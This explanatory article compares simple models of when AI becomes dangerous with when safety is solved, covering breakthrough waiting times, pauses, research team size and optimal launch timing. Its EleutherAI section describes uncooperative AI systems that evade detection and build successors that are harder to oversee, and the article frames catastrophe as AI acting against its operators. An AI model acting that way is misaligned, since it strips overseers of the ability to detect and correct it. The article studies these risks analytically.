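# Random safety breakthroughs against predictable capability growth: what simple models say about pauses, team size and early investment

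## The two clocks: when AI becomes dangerous and when safety is solved

A family of simple mathematical models examines whether safety research will finish in time to prevent an AI catastrophe by comparing two dates. The first is when AI systems become so capable that an unsolved safety problem would be catastrophic, for instance because the systems could act on a large scale against the wishes of the people running them and nobody knew how to prevent it. The second is when somebody solves the problem. In these models, things go well only if the solution comes first.

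In some of these models, capability grows smoothly with computing power, so anyone who knows the growth rate can forecast when AI will become dangerous. The date when safety is solved is much harder to forecast, because it depends on an insight that might come within a year or not for fifty years.

### The danger date

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system. Effective compute also counts better algorithms: if a new training method gets the same result from half the calculation, that is worth a doubling. Suppose that capability depends smoothly on effective compute (how far it really does is an empirical matter), and that the dangerous level needs K times as much as the best systems use today. If effective compute doubles every d years, the danger date T lies this many years away:

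T = d × log₂ K

If K is 1,000 and the doubling time is one year, T is about 10 years, because ten doublings multiply effective compute by 1,024. These inputs are illustrative, so the figures calculated from them here are not forecasts.

The formula makes it easy to calculate how some interventions change T. A one-year halt to growth adds one year to T, whether it comes now or in year nine, as long as growth then resumes at the old pace without catching up. Halving the growth rate now, so that effective compute doubles every two years, moves T from 10 to 20. Unlike a halt, a slowdown adds less time the later it starts. If it begins in year five, the remaining five doublings take ten years instead of five, which adds only five years to T.

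A tenfold error in the threshold changes T by only about 3.3 years in either direction. If AI becomes dangerous at 10,000 times today's effective compute, T is a little over 13 years. If it becomes dangerous at only 100 times, T is between six and seven years.

A single danger date is a simplification. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. State risks, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, while step risks arrive all at once with some transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classes the arrival of superintelligence as a step risk. A single danger date also treats the danger as a step, and it assumes the date is known. A model can drop that second assumption and keep capability predictable. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each of two firms advance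 its technology at a steady speed, while disaster strikes at random with a probability that depends on how far the leading firm has got. They point out that this is equivalent to a threshold whose position nobody knows. From here on, we assume for simplicity that T is 10 years and everybody knows it.

### The wait for a breakthrough

In these models, a safety breakthrough is an insight that removes all or most of the catastrophic risk, so a technique that only makes systems somewhat better behaved doesn't count. The arrival rate, λ, is the chance per year that researchers make the breakthrough, given that they haven't already made it. Economists and statisticians call this a hazard rate.

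The shared case sets λ at 0.05 a year. A fair picture is a twenty-sided die that researchers roll once a year, with one winning face. The chance of ten losing rolls in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or just under 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of a win within the decade. Research doesn't proceed in annual rolls, so the models cut the year into ever smaller slices, each with its own small chance of success. In the limit, the chance of a breakthrough by time t is

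1 − e^(−λt)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…. This is the exponential distribution of waiting times, and its average wait is 1/λ, here 20 years.

| Years from now | Chance that the breakthrough has come |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 40 | 86% |

The average is a poor guide to how long any single wait of this kind will last. A breakthrough with a 20-year average wait has a 39% chance of arriving within ten years, whereas a construction project that takes 20 years has no chance of meeting a ten-year deadline. Half the probability falls within the first 14 years, and a long tail of much later dates pulls the average up to 20. Even if the average wait were 10 years, matching the danger date, the breakthrough would come too late more than a third of the time.

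The exponential distribution is memoryless. Earlier rolls of the die don't affect later ones, so a team that has searched for ten years without success still has a 5% chance per year and an average wait of 20 more years, the same as when it started.

For success, somebody must find the solution and the developers of the most capable systems must adopt it, both before T. If adoption takes two years, the discovery has to come by year eight, and the chance of success falls from 39% to 33%. The shared case sets this lag to zero, so it overstates the chance of success.

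### Where the modelling comes from

Economists have used this mathematics since the late 1970s to study patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each of several identical firms invests a sum of money and finishes at a random time. That time follows an exponential distribution whose rate depends on the size of the investment, and the first firm to finish takes the whole prize.

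Two parts of Loury's set-up carry over directly. First, when firms search independently, their rates add, so ten firms with a rate of 0.005 each have a combined rate of 0.05. Second, a firm's chance of having won by time t is its share of the combined rate multiplied by the chance that at least one firm has succeeded by then. The formula above gives that second chance, with the combined rate in place of λ.

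Loury concluded that each firm invests less as it faces more rivals, although the first invention still comes sooner on average. His model has firms pay up front. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, had firms also keep paying until one succeeds, and found that each firm then spends more as it faces more rivals. Because changing when firms pay reversed the effect of competition on spending, there is reason to be careful about drawing policy conclusions directly from models this small.

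A deadline also appeared early in this literature. In Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982), firms choose how fast to build up knowledge, but the date of success is random, "influenced, but not determined" by what they spend. The race ends at a fixed time T, which she called the "calendar date of Doomsday", though she allowed a milder reading in which the firms give up. In equilibrium, firms work harder as T approaches, so the chance of success per year rises. The shared case holds λ constant, so it leaves out any last-minute rush.

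*Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) contains the closest formal match, a patent race with a deadline in which an invention that arrives late earns nothing. The chance that at least one firm beats the deadline also has the form 1 − e^(−λT). In that model, an organiser picks the deadline that draws the most effort from the firms, which equals one firm's average wait for an invention. Growth in compute, rather than anyone's wish to motivate researchers, sets the danger date, and policy can at most move it.

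### What memorylessness leaves out

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, criticised memoryless patent-race models because they assume that a firm's past effort has no bearing on its present chances. Under that assumption, ten years of research leave a field no nearer its goal, and knowledge has no value until the moment of success. He let the hazard rate depend on both current effort and a stock of knowledge, which grows with research and can decay as people leave or forget. The memoryless race is the special case in which the stock has no effect on the hazard rate.

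The choice matters for the shared case, because two forecasters who agree on the average wait could still differ by a factor of two on the odds of success by year ten. At the opposite extreme from the memoryless model, only accumulated knowledge counts, none of it decays and effort is constant, so the yearly chance of a breakthrough climbs in a straight line from zero. If the average wait is still 20 years, the chance of success by year ten is about 18%, less than half the memoryless figure. The yearly chance doesn't pass 5% until the thirteenth year, after the danger date.

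Uncertainty about λ also undoes memorylessness, and in this case a long wait is discouraging. *Scarcity of Ideas and Optimal R&D Policy* (Basov, Erkal and colleagues, 2024) treats ideas as a scarce resource that reaches random people at random times and limits the rate of innovation whatever the incentives. When the planner in the model does not know the arrival rate, a long wait makes ideas look scarcer. The process is still memoryless for any fixed λ, but the wait changes the planner's estimate of λ. If λ is equally likely to be 0.09 or 0.01, its expected value is 0.05. After ten years without a breakthrough, the probability of the lower value has risen to about 69%, and the expected rate has dropped to 0.035.

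Reinganum defended the exponential distribution for a researcher with an extremely "diffuse" prior, who thinks each new piece of knowledge is as likely as any other to be the one that works. That assumption seems reasonable for a field that can't yet say what its solution would look like, but poor for one that already knows roughly how to reach it. In either case, the memoryless model is the simplest place to start, and comparing other models with it makes their differences easiest to see.

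### From chosen safety to found safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known early race model for AI, puts the uncertainty in the teams' capabilities instead. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a large µ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

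Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance where s = µ/(en), as long as that is below 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle at 1/5, which gives an 80% chance.

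With the same inputs, the chance of disaster rises to two-thirds if the two teams learn their own capabilities, whether or not they also learn each other's. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information increases the risk, and people tend to remember this result.

In that model, a team can always choose complete safety if it accepts a lower chance of winning. The only problem is incentives, so a lone developer would choose s = 1. In the two-clock models, by contrast, capability follows a schedule and safety is the random part. A lone developer with perfect motives can still fail, because it can't choose to have the insight it needs. On the figures above, it fails 61% of the time. Incentives still matter for adoption, since a racing team may not use a known solution, but good incentives alone won't produce the solution.

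Fudenberg and Koh also make capability predictable, but their model has no safety research. Risk depends only on how far the technology has advanced, so a firm reduces it by stopping development permanently, and nobody learns anything while development is stopped. If the model included a search for a safety breakthrough, extra time would itself be valuable because researchers could use it to find one.

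### Four practical questions

Slower growth in compute delays the date when AI becomes dangerous and gives researchers more years to solve safety. But each extra year also delays whatever benefits AI would bring, while ordinary deaths and other catastrophes continue.

A fixed pause lasts for a time set in advance, while a contingent pause lasts until a stated event, such as a breakthrough that experts recognise as one. Two industry leaders quoted by Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that they would favour pausing if every competitor did the same.

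Under Loury's addition rule, doubling the number of independent research groups doubles the arrival rate, which in the shared case would raise the chance of success from 39% to 63%. But real groups are not fully independent, because they read the same papers and try the same ideas. Some work also needs serial time, meaning calendar time that extra staff cannot shorten.

The value of starting early depends on whether safety knowledge accumulates. In the memoryless model, an early year of research has a 5% chance of solving safety, but a year without a breakthrough does nothing to improve the chances in later years. If knowledge accumulates from year to year, that early research still helps later.

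## The view that safety improves steadily

Much day-to-day safety work progresses gradually and doesn't depend on a lucky breakthrough. Researchers test AI systems, fix the faults they find and build tools that make the next fault easier to find. Each piece of work makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, and most of it stays useful when the next system arrives. In steady models, which are based on this picture, safety knowledge accumulates, or risk falls, at a predictable rate.

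EleutherAI, a research group that published a mathematical model of AI oversight in 2026, describes a growing stock of monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data that covers more and more known kinds of misbehaviour. This stock can grow steadily because adding another monitor takes effort but no exceptional insight. The group also argues that returns on investment in AI research have been very smooth and predictable. For forecasting, it suggests assuming that even a breakthrough in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) would require about as much investment as past safety progress. Individual projects in capability research succeed or fail unpredictably, but their combined progress has followed a trend, and the same could be true of safety.

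Holders of this view also expect safety work to get easier. Researchers today must study the predecessors of the systems that will eventually matter. Once they have those systems, they can probe them under controlled conditions and use them to speed up the research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

### A stock to fill or a risk to lower

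The steady view has two versions, which treat deadlines very differently. In the first, safety requires a fixed stock of knowledge, and success is impossible until the stock is complete and certain from then on. If the field needs 20 years to build that stock at its present pace and the danger date is 10 years away, failure is certain. A ten-year halt to capability growth would make success certain, but a nine-year halt would not help at all.

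*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) derives such a requirement for a scenario in which a regulator caps the danger of catastrophe at just under 5% a month. If nobody had learned anything about safety, using the most capable system would create about 57 times the danger the cap allows, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so meeting the cap takes at least about 17 months. The scenario allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline.

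The other version has no finishing line. The risk of catastrophe at launch starts at some level R0 and shrinks by a constant proportion:

R(t) = R0 × e^(−kt)

Here k is the yearly rate of safety progress. If the initial risk R0 is 50% and k is 0.05, the risk falls to about 30% after ten years, and an eleventh year lowers it by another 1.5 percentage points. Each year of delay lowers the risk somewhat, without any single year being decisive.

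Uncertainty can make the first version look like the second. Suppose nobody knows how large the required stock is, and any amount from zero to 40 years of work is equally likely. The chance of having enough then rises by 2.5 percentage points a year and reaches 25% by year ten. A forecaster would draw a smooth line, even though the research would go from failure to success in one day.

### When to launch if risk falls steadily

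Bostrom assumes that safety improves steadily and asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, if they can choose the date. He compares humanity to a patient with serious heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The surgeons may improve if the patient waits, but the disease may kill the patient first.

Bostrom starts by assuming that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone at once, while a successful one would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would be the better choice at any risk of failure below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40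 people would have without a launch. The calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist, and Bostrom leaves future generations for later work.

Once waiting makes a launch safer, the question becomes how long to wait. A simplified version of his model shows the trade-off most clearly. The background loss rate, m, is the yearly chance of losing the benefits of AI while waiting, through ordinary deaths or other catastrophes. For someone with 40 years left on average, it is 1/40, or 0.025. The chance of living until a launch at time t and then surviving it is

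e^(−mt) × (1 − R(t))

Waiting slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is m × (1 − R), since a person who dies in the meantime loses only the launches that would have gone well. The benefit is k × R, the yearly fall in the risk. At first the benefit is larger, but it shrinks as the risk does. The best moment to launch comes when the two are equal, which happens when the risk has fallen to

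R* = m / (m + k)

With m at 0.025 and k at 0.05, R* is one third. A risk that starts at 50% takes 8.1 years to fall that far. On these numbers, even a perfectly informed and patient planner would launch with a 33% chance of killing everyone, because waiting for the risk to fall to 32% would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of living until launch | Chance of living through a successful launch |
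|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 39% | 88% | 54% |
| 8.1 | 33% | 82% | 54% |
| 10 | 30% | 78% | 54% |
| 20 | 18% | 61% | 49% |

The values in the last column differ little. Launching at the best time, 8.1 years, raises the chance of success by only about 4 percentage points over launching at once, and any date between year five and year twelve comes within one point of the best. In this case, finding the exact date matters much less than avoiding a very long wait.

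The full model, in Appendix A of Bostrom's paper, counts expected years of life. It includes the years people live before the launch and the small death rate, m1, that remains after a successful one. The best waiting time is then

t* = (1/k) × ln[R0 × (m + k) / (m − m1)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. A value of 1 or less inside the brackets means launching at once. With m1 at 1/1,400, the worked case gives 8.7 years and a risk of 32%. Setting m1 to zero brings back the simpler answer of 8.1 years and 33%.

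Bostrom tabulates the best delay for a wide range of starting risks and rates of progress. The table below reproduces the pattern from his formula. The entries are years of waiting, and the columns show the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

| Starting risk | 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
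| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 35.5 | 22.1 | 15.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

In the 50% row, the best delay is short when progress is either very fast or very slow. When progress is very fast, the risk soon falls low enough to launch, and when it is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk while people keep dying. If research removes less than about 2.3% of the risk each year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. The longest delay, about 9.6 years, comes when research removes between 7% and 8% a year. In the bottom row, even slow progress justifies a long wait, because launching with a 99% risk is worse than never launching.

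That result is uncomfortable because evidence that safety research is going badly would normally seem like a reason to hold back. It depends heavily on m. For a planner who cared only about humanity's long-run survival, m would exclude ordinary deaths and cover only other catastrophes. At an illustrative m of 0.001, the worked case gives a wait of about 65 years and a launch at 2% risk. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be best from this impersonal point of view. Time preferences also matter, even for people who count only present lives. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before, his formula with discounting lengthens the wait from 8.7 to about 15.4 years. A large enough improvement in the quality of life after launch favors a shorter wait.

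Bostrom doesn't think the rate of progress will be constant. In a more detailed model, safety improves moderately until the first system capable of superintelligence exists. It then improves very rapidly for weeks or months, quickly for about another year, and more and more slowly after that. The best plan is often to reach that point without delay and then pause for months or a few years, while the gains are large. Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by driving development into secret programmes, and that his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

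### Danger during the climb

In Bostrom's model, all the danger from AI comes at launch. Gan's model spreads the danger over a takeoff period, which begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A leading company at full speed gets through this period in 18 months. Its computing power doubles every six months, and it divides that power among paying customers, capability research and safety research.

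Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan describes it by adapting Bostrom's distinction between state and step risks. State hazard builds up for as long as a system of a given capability is in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties are still unknown, so it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. If safety knowledge did not improve, a slower takeoff would be more dangerous, because it would involve the same step hazard and more months of state hazard.

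Safety knowledge is what makes extra time useful. Gan represents it as a stock, S, that reduces both kinds of danger by the same proportion:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard at a given capability and pace. Knowledge gained on today's systems also reduces the hazard from every later one. The stock grows faster when the company gives safety research more computing power, but with sharply diminishing returns. Raising the share from the usual 5% to 100%, a twentyfold increase, speeds up learning by a factor of only 2.7.

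The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole takeoff. At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%. Three quarters of H comes from the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

To estimate how quickly S grows, Gan needed to know how much danger a given amount of research removes, which no one has measured. Gan therefore relied on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The 18 months and the 75% come from the group's worked example, as does a guess that risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual share and computing power doesn't grow.

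For a year's pause to bring the risk down to 40%, S must grow by 0.086 a month, so each month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. After twelve months, 36% of the later danger remains, which reduces its total from 1.39 to 0.49. Existing systems stay in use during the pause, which adds about 0.02. The new total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40% probability.

The same reasoning gives a formula for the value of one month's pause, if the company afterwards resumes exactly the path it was on:

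v = gA − w

A is the total hazard still ahead, g is the knowledge that a month of research adds to S, and w is the hazard of spending a month at the present level. At the start of the takeoff, v is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A full year's pause saves 0.875, which is less than twelve times 0.117 because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next month to remove. Later in the takeoff, w rises and A shrinks, until a pause adds more hazard than it removes.

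Gan points out that this is the same balance as in Bostrom's model and in an earlier one by Binder (2021). Another period of learning removes some of the danger ahead, but waiting carries its own risk. In Bostrom's model, the patient may die of ordinary causes while waiting, whereas Gan counts only the danger from AI systems already in use.

The effect of slower development depends heavily on whether danger rises with capability. A companion paper, Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that slower development makes a catastrophe more likely in one special case, where all the danger comes from having systems in use and is the same at every level of capability. Slowing down then adds months of exposure, and the added knowledge arrives too late to make up for it.

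All these numbers describe a scenario. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls the 75% and 40% figures judgments and treats 75% as the upper end of a range, with 25% as the lower case. In the lower case, Gan assumes the safety regime cuts the risk to 10%, which reduces the total hazard by the same proportion as the cut from 75% to 40%. The lower case therefore assumes less danger but the same speed of safety research.

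That speed depends heavily on the original guess. If a year's pause brought the risk down only to 60%, each month of research would remove about 3.6% of later danger instead of 8.3%. The fitted rate is also about twenty times the k of 0.05 in the worked example above, with both expressed per year. Some difference makes sense, because Gan's research happens when AI is already doing much of the work. But estimates of how quickly safety improves can still vary widely among people who agree that it improves steadily.

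### Smooth failure

Safety can also worsen gradually. EleutherAI models the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI as two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee AI and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative labour produces successors that are harder to oversee and correct. Some cooperative labour accidentally produces uncooperative systems, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

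People and cooperative AI systems keep building tools that detect and fix misbehaviour. But automation creates new places where misbehaviour can go unnoticed, and uncooperative systems find ways to evade detection. The outcome depends on whether the tools improve faster than these problems grow, so overall safety can decline even if the tools improve every year.

On the central estimates, the uncooperative share of AI labour starts at 5%, crosses 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour in importance, then rises slowly towards 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Halving the leakage would keep the share below 10%, and so would roughly tripling investment in monitoring. When the group ran many simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, 35% ended well.

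Failure in this model is "generally smooth", with no single day on which people hand over control, and it can be hard to notice. Observed misbehaviour tends to rise on the bad paths, but every good path in the simulations had a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. People watching the figures could have good reason to raise an alarm, but they could never be sure that things were going well.

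EleutherAI acknowledges that the results are smooth because the model holds its main rates constant. A sudden jump in leakage would produce an abrupt failure instead. The model also can't easily represent sudden improvements in safety. The group tried to reproduce *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which one branch ends well after researchers slow development and make an alignment breakthrough. Cutting leakage to nearly zero would mimic the breakthrough, but past safety research offers no basis for estimating what such a change would require.

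### If progress comes in jumps

A smooth curve and a random breakthrough can have exactly the same formula. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. The chance that AGI is safe after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ). Tan justifies the curve by diminishing returns: early research helps a lot and later research helps less. (The paper is mainly about the race. Because a catastrophe would hit both states equally, its size drops out of the choice between deploying first and letting the rival do so.)

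With λ at 0.05, Tan's formula gives a 39% chance of safety after ten years. If λ measures steady learning, anyone who deploys in year ten faces a 61% risk. If λ is the arrival rate of a breakthrough, there is a 39% chance that somebody has already solved the problem and deployment is safe. Otherwise, deployment is as dangerous as it was on the first day. The two interpretations give the same odds to someone who fixes the deployment date in advance and learns nothing along the way, but different odds to someone who can see whether the breakthrough has happened.

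The 8.1-year result assumes that the risk shrinks by about 5% every year. Suppose instead that it stays at 50% until a breakthrough removes it completely, and that the breakthrough has an arrival rate of 0.05 a year. The average risk follows the same curve as before and reaches 33% after 8.1 years, but the actual risk at that point is either zero, with a probability of one third, or still 50%, with a probability of two thirds. If the breakthrough hasn't come, a planner who launches on schedule takes the same 50% risk that the delay was supposed to reduce.

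Such a planner would also have no reason to stick to the schedule. If 8.1 years pass without a breakthrough, the remaining problem is identical to the original one, so any reason to wait 8.1 years at the start is also a reason to wait another 8.1. This doesn't happen in the steady model, because the risk has fallen by then. If the breakthrough is random, the natural plan is a contingent pause, which lasts until the breakthrough happens rather than until a set date.

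Jumps also make it hard to estimate k from experience. After ten years without a breakthrough, safety progress appears to be zero. With that estimate and a starting risk of 50%, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch at once, because waiting seems to achieve nothing. Yet even if the average wait for a breakthrough is 20 years, a decade without one is more likely than not. If nobody knows the arrival rate, such a decade is some evidence that the rate is low, but much weaker evidence than it would be under a model of steady progress.

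Bostrom partly addresses this by adding safety tests. The planner no longer knows how dangerous the first capable system is. Its initial risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Every time research cuts the risk by a fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after repeated failures, rather than launch on a fixed date. But the tests provide evidence only about how dangerous the system was to begin with. The risk still declines on a known schedule, so the planner never has to worry that research will stop producing results.

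Steady improvement is a good approximation if safety progress comes mostly in small jumps, as a defender of this view can argue, but it can be a poor one if the jumps are large and rare. If each advance removes 1% of the remaining risk and five arrive in an average year, at random times, a risk that starts at 50% will usually be between 28% and 33% after ten years. If each advance instead halves the risk and one arrives every 14 years on average, the average pace in halvings per year is nearly the same. But there is a 49% chance that no advance arrives in ten years and the risk stays at 50%.

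## The view that safety waits on one randomly timed insight

The largest jump would be a single insight that solved the whole problem. An online argument from March 2021 contains a plain statement of this view. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had drafted an essay proposing that researchers practise alignment on AI systems that already outperform people at some narrow task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, commented on the draft. Their colleague Rob Bensinger published the conversation as *MIRI comments on Cotra's "Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models"*. MIRI (2021) told its newsletter readers that the conversation touched on some of its more important views.

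Cotra wasn't sure that a single, fairly clean method could align AI at every level of capability, but she thought that if one existed, her programme would probably lead people to it sooner. Yudkowsky answered that a textbook from the future might contain such a method, but that nobody would find it in time. He pointed to how long researchers took to replace the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function applied to the numbers passed between a neural network's layers, with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU is much simpler, since it only replaces negative numbers with zero, and it usually works much better. The switch took "multiple decades", so he expected researchers to still be using the equivalent of sigmoids when dangerous AI arrived.

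A reader replied that the same history fits a more hopeful model, in which simple, powerful insights take decades on average because each has only a small chance of turning up at any given moment. Some take minutes and others take decades. The reader estimated a 10% to 20% chance of having the insight in time if the average wait is decades and only years remain, and thought people could noticeably raise that chance. With a 20-year average wait, those odds correspond to a deadline between 2.1 and 4.5 years away.

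Another reader sided with Yudkowsky because a clean method would probably need several insights, and the first reader seems to have accepted this. Needing several insights lowers the odds, but the effect of randomness alone is easiest to see when only one is needed.

*"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists more slow discoveries. Researchers proposed neural networks in 1943, but about six decades passed before anyone thought of shrinking a network's initial random weights by the right constant to keep the numbers from growing too large in later layers. The idea of taking larger training steps when tiny corrections keep pointing the same way apparently dates from 2012. The supplement concludes that nobody can count on a solution arriving within two years just because it has become important.

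The random model implies that conclusion. The examples are weaker evidence that the next insight will take decades, because the supplement chose them for being slow. Researchers had the ReLU function by about 1970, but the field took decades longer to learn how well it worked in deep networks. An arrival rate for safety insights therefore has to include the time it takes to recognize an idea's value as well as the time it takes for the idea to first appear.

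### The chance of having the insight in time

By the waiting-time formula given earlier, the chance of having the insight before the danger date, T, is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

In the shared case, λT is 0.5 and P is 39%. P depends only on the product λT, so twice the time at half the rate gives the same probability. If the rate changes, its total over the period replaces λT. For example, a rate that rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.10 per year over the decade adds up to 0.75, which gives a 53% chance.

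Adding a little time at the end raises P at the rate

λe^(−λT)

which is the yearly chance of a breakthrough multiplied by the chance that nobody has made one by T. In the shared case, this comes to 3.0 percentage points per extra year. Someone who actually reaches year ten without a breakthrough has a better reason to want another year, since it then offers a 4.9% chance of success. The figure is lower from today's standpoint because there is a 39% chance that nobody will need the extra year.

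Extra time helps little if the problem is easy, because researchers have probably solved it already, or if it is extremely hard, because one more year is unlikely to be enough. For a given T, the gain is largest at λ = 1/T, where its derivative with respect to λ, (1 − λT)e^(−λT), equals zero. At that point, the average wait equals the time available.

| Average wait | Chance of success by year 10 | Gain per extra year at year 10 |
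|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 99% | 0.3 points |
| 5 years | 86% | 2.7 points |
| 10 years | 63% | 3.7 points |
| 20 years | 39% | 3.0 points |
| 50 years | 18% | 1.6 points |
| 200 years | 5% | 0.5 points |

Two people who disagree about whether the average wait is 5 years or 20 have very different expectations of success, but they should value an extra year nearly equally.

### If there may be nothing to find

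The formula so far assumes that a solution exists and that somebody will eventually find it. If the probability of that is only q, the chance of success becomes

P = q × (1 − e^(−λT))

With q at 80%, the probability in the shared case falls from 39% to 31%, and it cannot exceed 80% however much time is available. The gain from an extra year shrinks in the same proportion, from 3.0 points to 2.4.

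The right value of q depends partly on how researchers look for faults. Trial and error exposes only faults that cause visible failures, so researchers could test and fix weaker systems indefinitely without removing a fatal fault that shows no symptoms until a system is very powerful. A theory of what happens inside the systems might expose such a fault. Someone who expects faults like this would set q close to zero for trial and error and higher for theory.

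Failure is also evidence about q. After t years without success, the probability that a solution exists has fallen to

q(t) = q × e^(−λt) / [q × e^(−λt) + 1 − q]

An initial 80% probability that a breakthrough is possible falls to 71% after ten years without one, 60% after twenty and 35% after forty. Over those forty years, the annual chance of a breakthrough falls from 4% to 1.8%. A search that might be hopeless therefore isn't memoryless, even when λ is known.

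Readers raised this problem in comments on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a 2014 Global Priorities Project post by Owen Cotton-Barratt. One asked how long Cotton-Barratt would expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. He agreed that his method assumed the task was possible, and suggested multiplying the value of the work by the probability that it is. Another reader imagined an engineer who starts 25% confident that a bridge design can meet its constraints and, after a certain time without success, is less than 10% confident. If the chance of finding a workable design, when one exists, is constant over time, the engineer's confidence would fall to 10% after about 1.1 times the average wait to find one.

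### The same average risk as steady progress

As with Tan's formula, a risk that stays at R0 until a breakthrough removes it has the same average as a steadily declining risk with k = λ:

average risk = R0 × e^(−λt)

This match still holds with the complications above. For instance, a 20% chance that no solution exists has the same effect on the average as a solution that is certain to exist but leaves 20% of the risk.

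The match also holds for every case in between. Suppose advances arrive at random, averaging μ a year, and each removes a share f of the remaining risk. In a short time dt, an advance arrives with probability μ × dt, so the average risk shrinks at the rate μf. Any combination in which μf equals 0.05 produces the same average curve. In the table below, the risk starts at 50% in every row.

| How progress comes | Average risk at year 10 | Chance that the risk is still 50% at year 10 | Chance of living through a successful launch under the best policy |
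|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothly, at a rate of 0.05 a year | 30% | 0% | 54.4% |
| Five advances a year on average, each removing 1% | 30% | almost 0% | 54.5% |
| One advance every 10 years on average, each halving the risk | 30% | 37% | 60.0% |
| One advance every 20 years on average, removing all of it | 30% | 61% | 66.7% |

(The third row has a halving every 10 years on average. The 14-year figure given earlier matches the average number of halvings, which is not quite the same as matching the average risk.)

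The rows differ in how much people can learn by watching progress. They can learn a great deal if progress depends on one breakthrough, but nothing if it is smooth and its rate is already known.

The last column shows how much that knowledge is worth in the simplified version of Bostrom's launch model, with a background loss rate of 0.025 a year and a planner who sees each advance as it comes. For a single breakthrough, the best policy is to wait for it, and it comes before the loss with probability λ/(λ + m), or 0.05/0.075, which is two thirds. If advances halve the risk, the planner launches after the first one, which arrives in time with probability 80% and leaves a 75% chance of a good launch. In every row, the best rule is to launch once the current risk is below m/(m + k), here one third. When progress comes in jumps, only a planner who can see the advances can follow this rule. One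 who can't see them has to pick a date and has a 54.4% chance of a good launch in every row, so recognising a single breakthrough is worth about 12 percentage points.

Mistaking false breakthroughs for real ones reduces that gain. Suppose researchers also announce false breakthroughs, which look just like real ones, at a rate of 0.01 a year. The first announcement is then real with probability 0.05/0.06, or five sixths, by the same rule that gives a firm's chance of winning a patent race. A planner who launches on the first announcement faces a risk of about 8%, one sixth of the original 50%.

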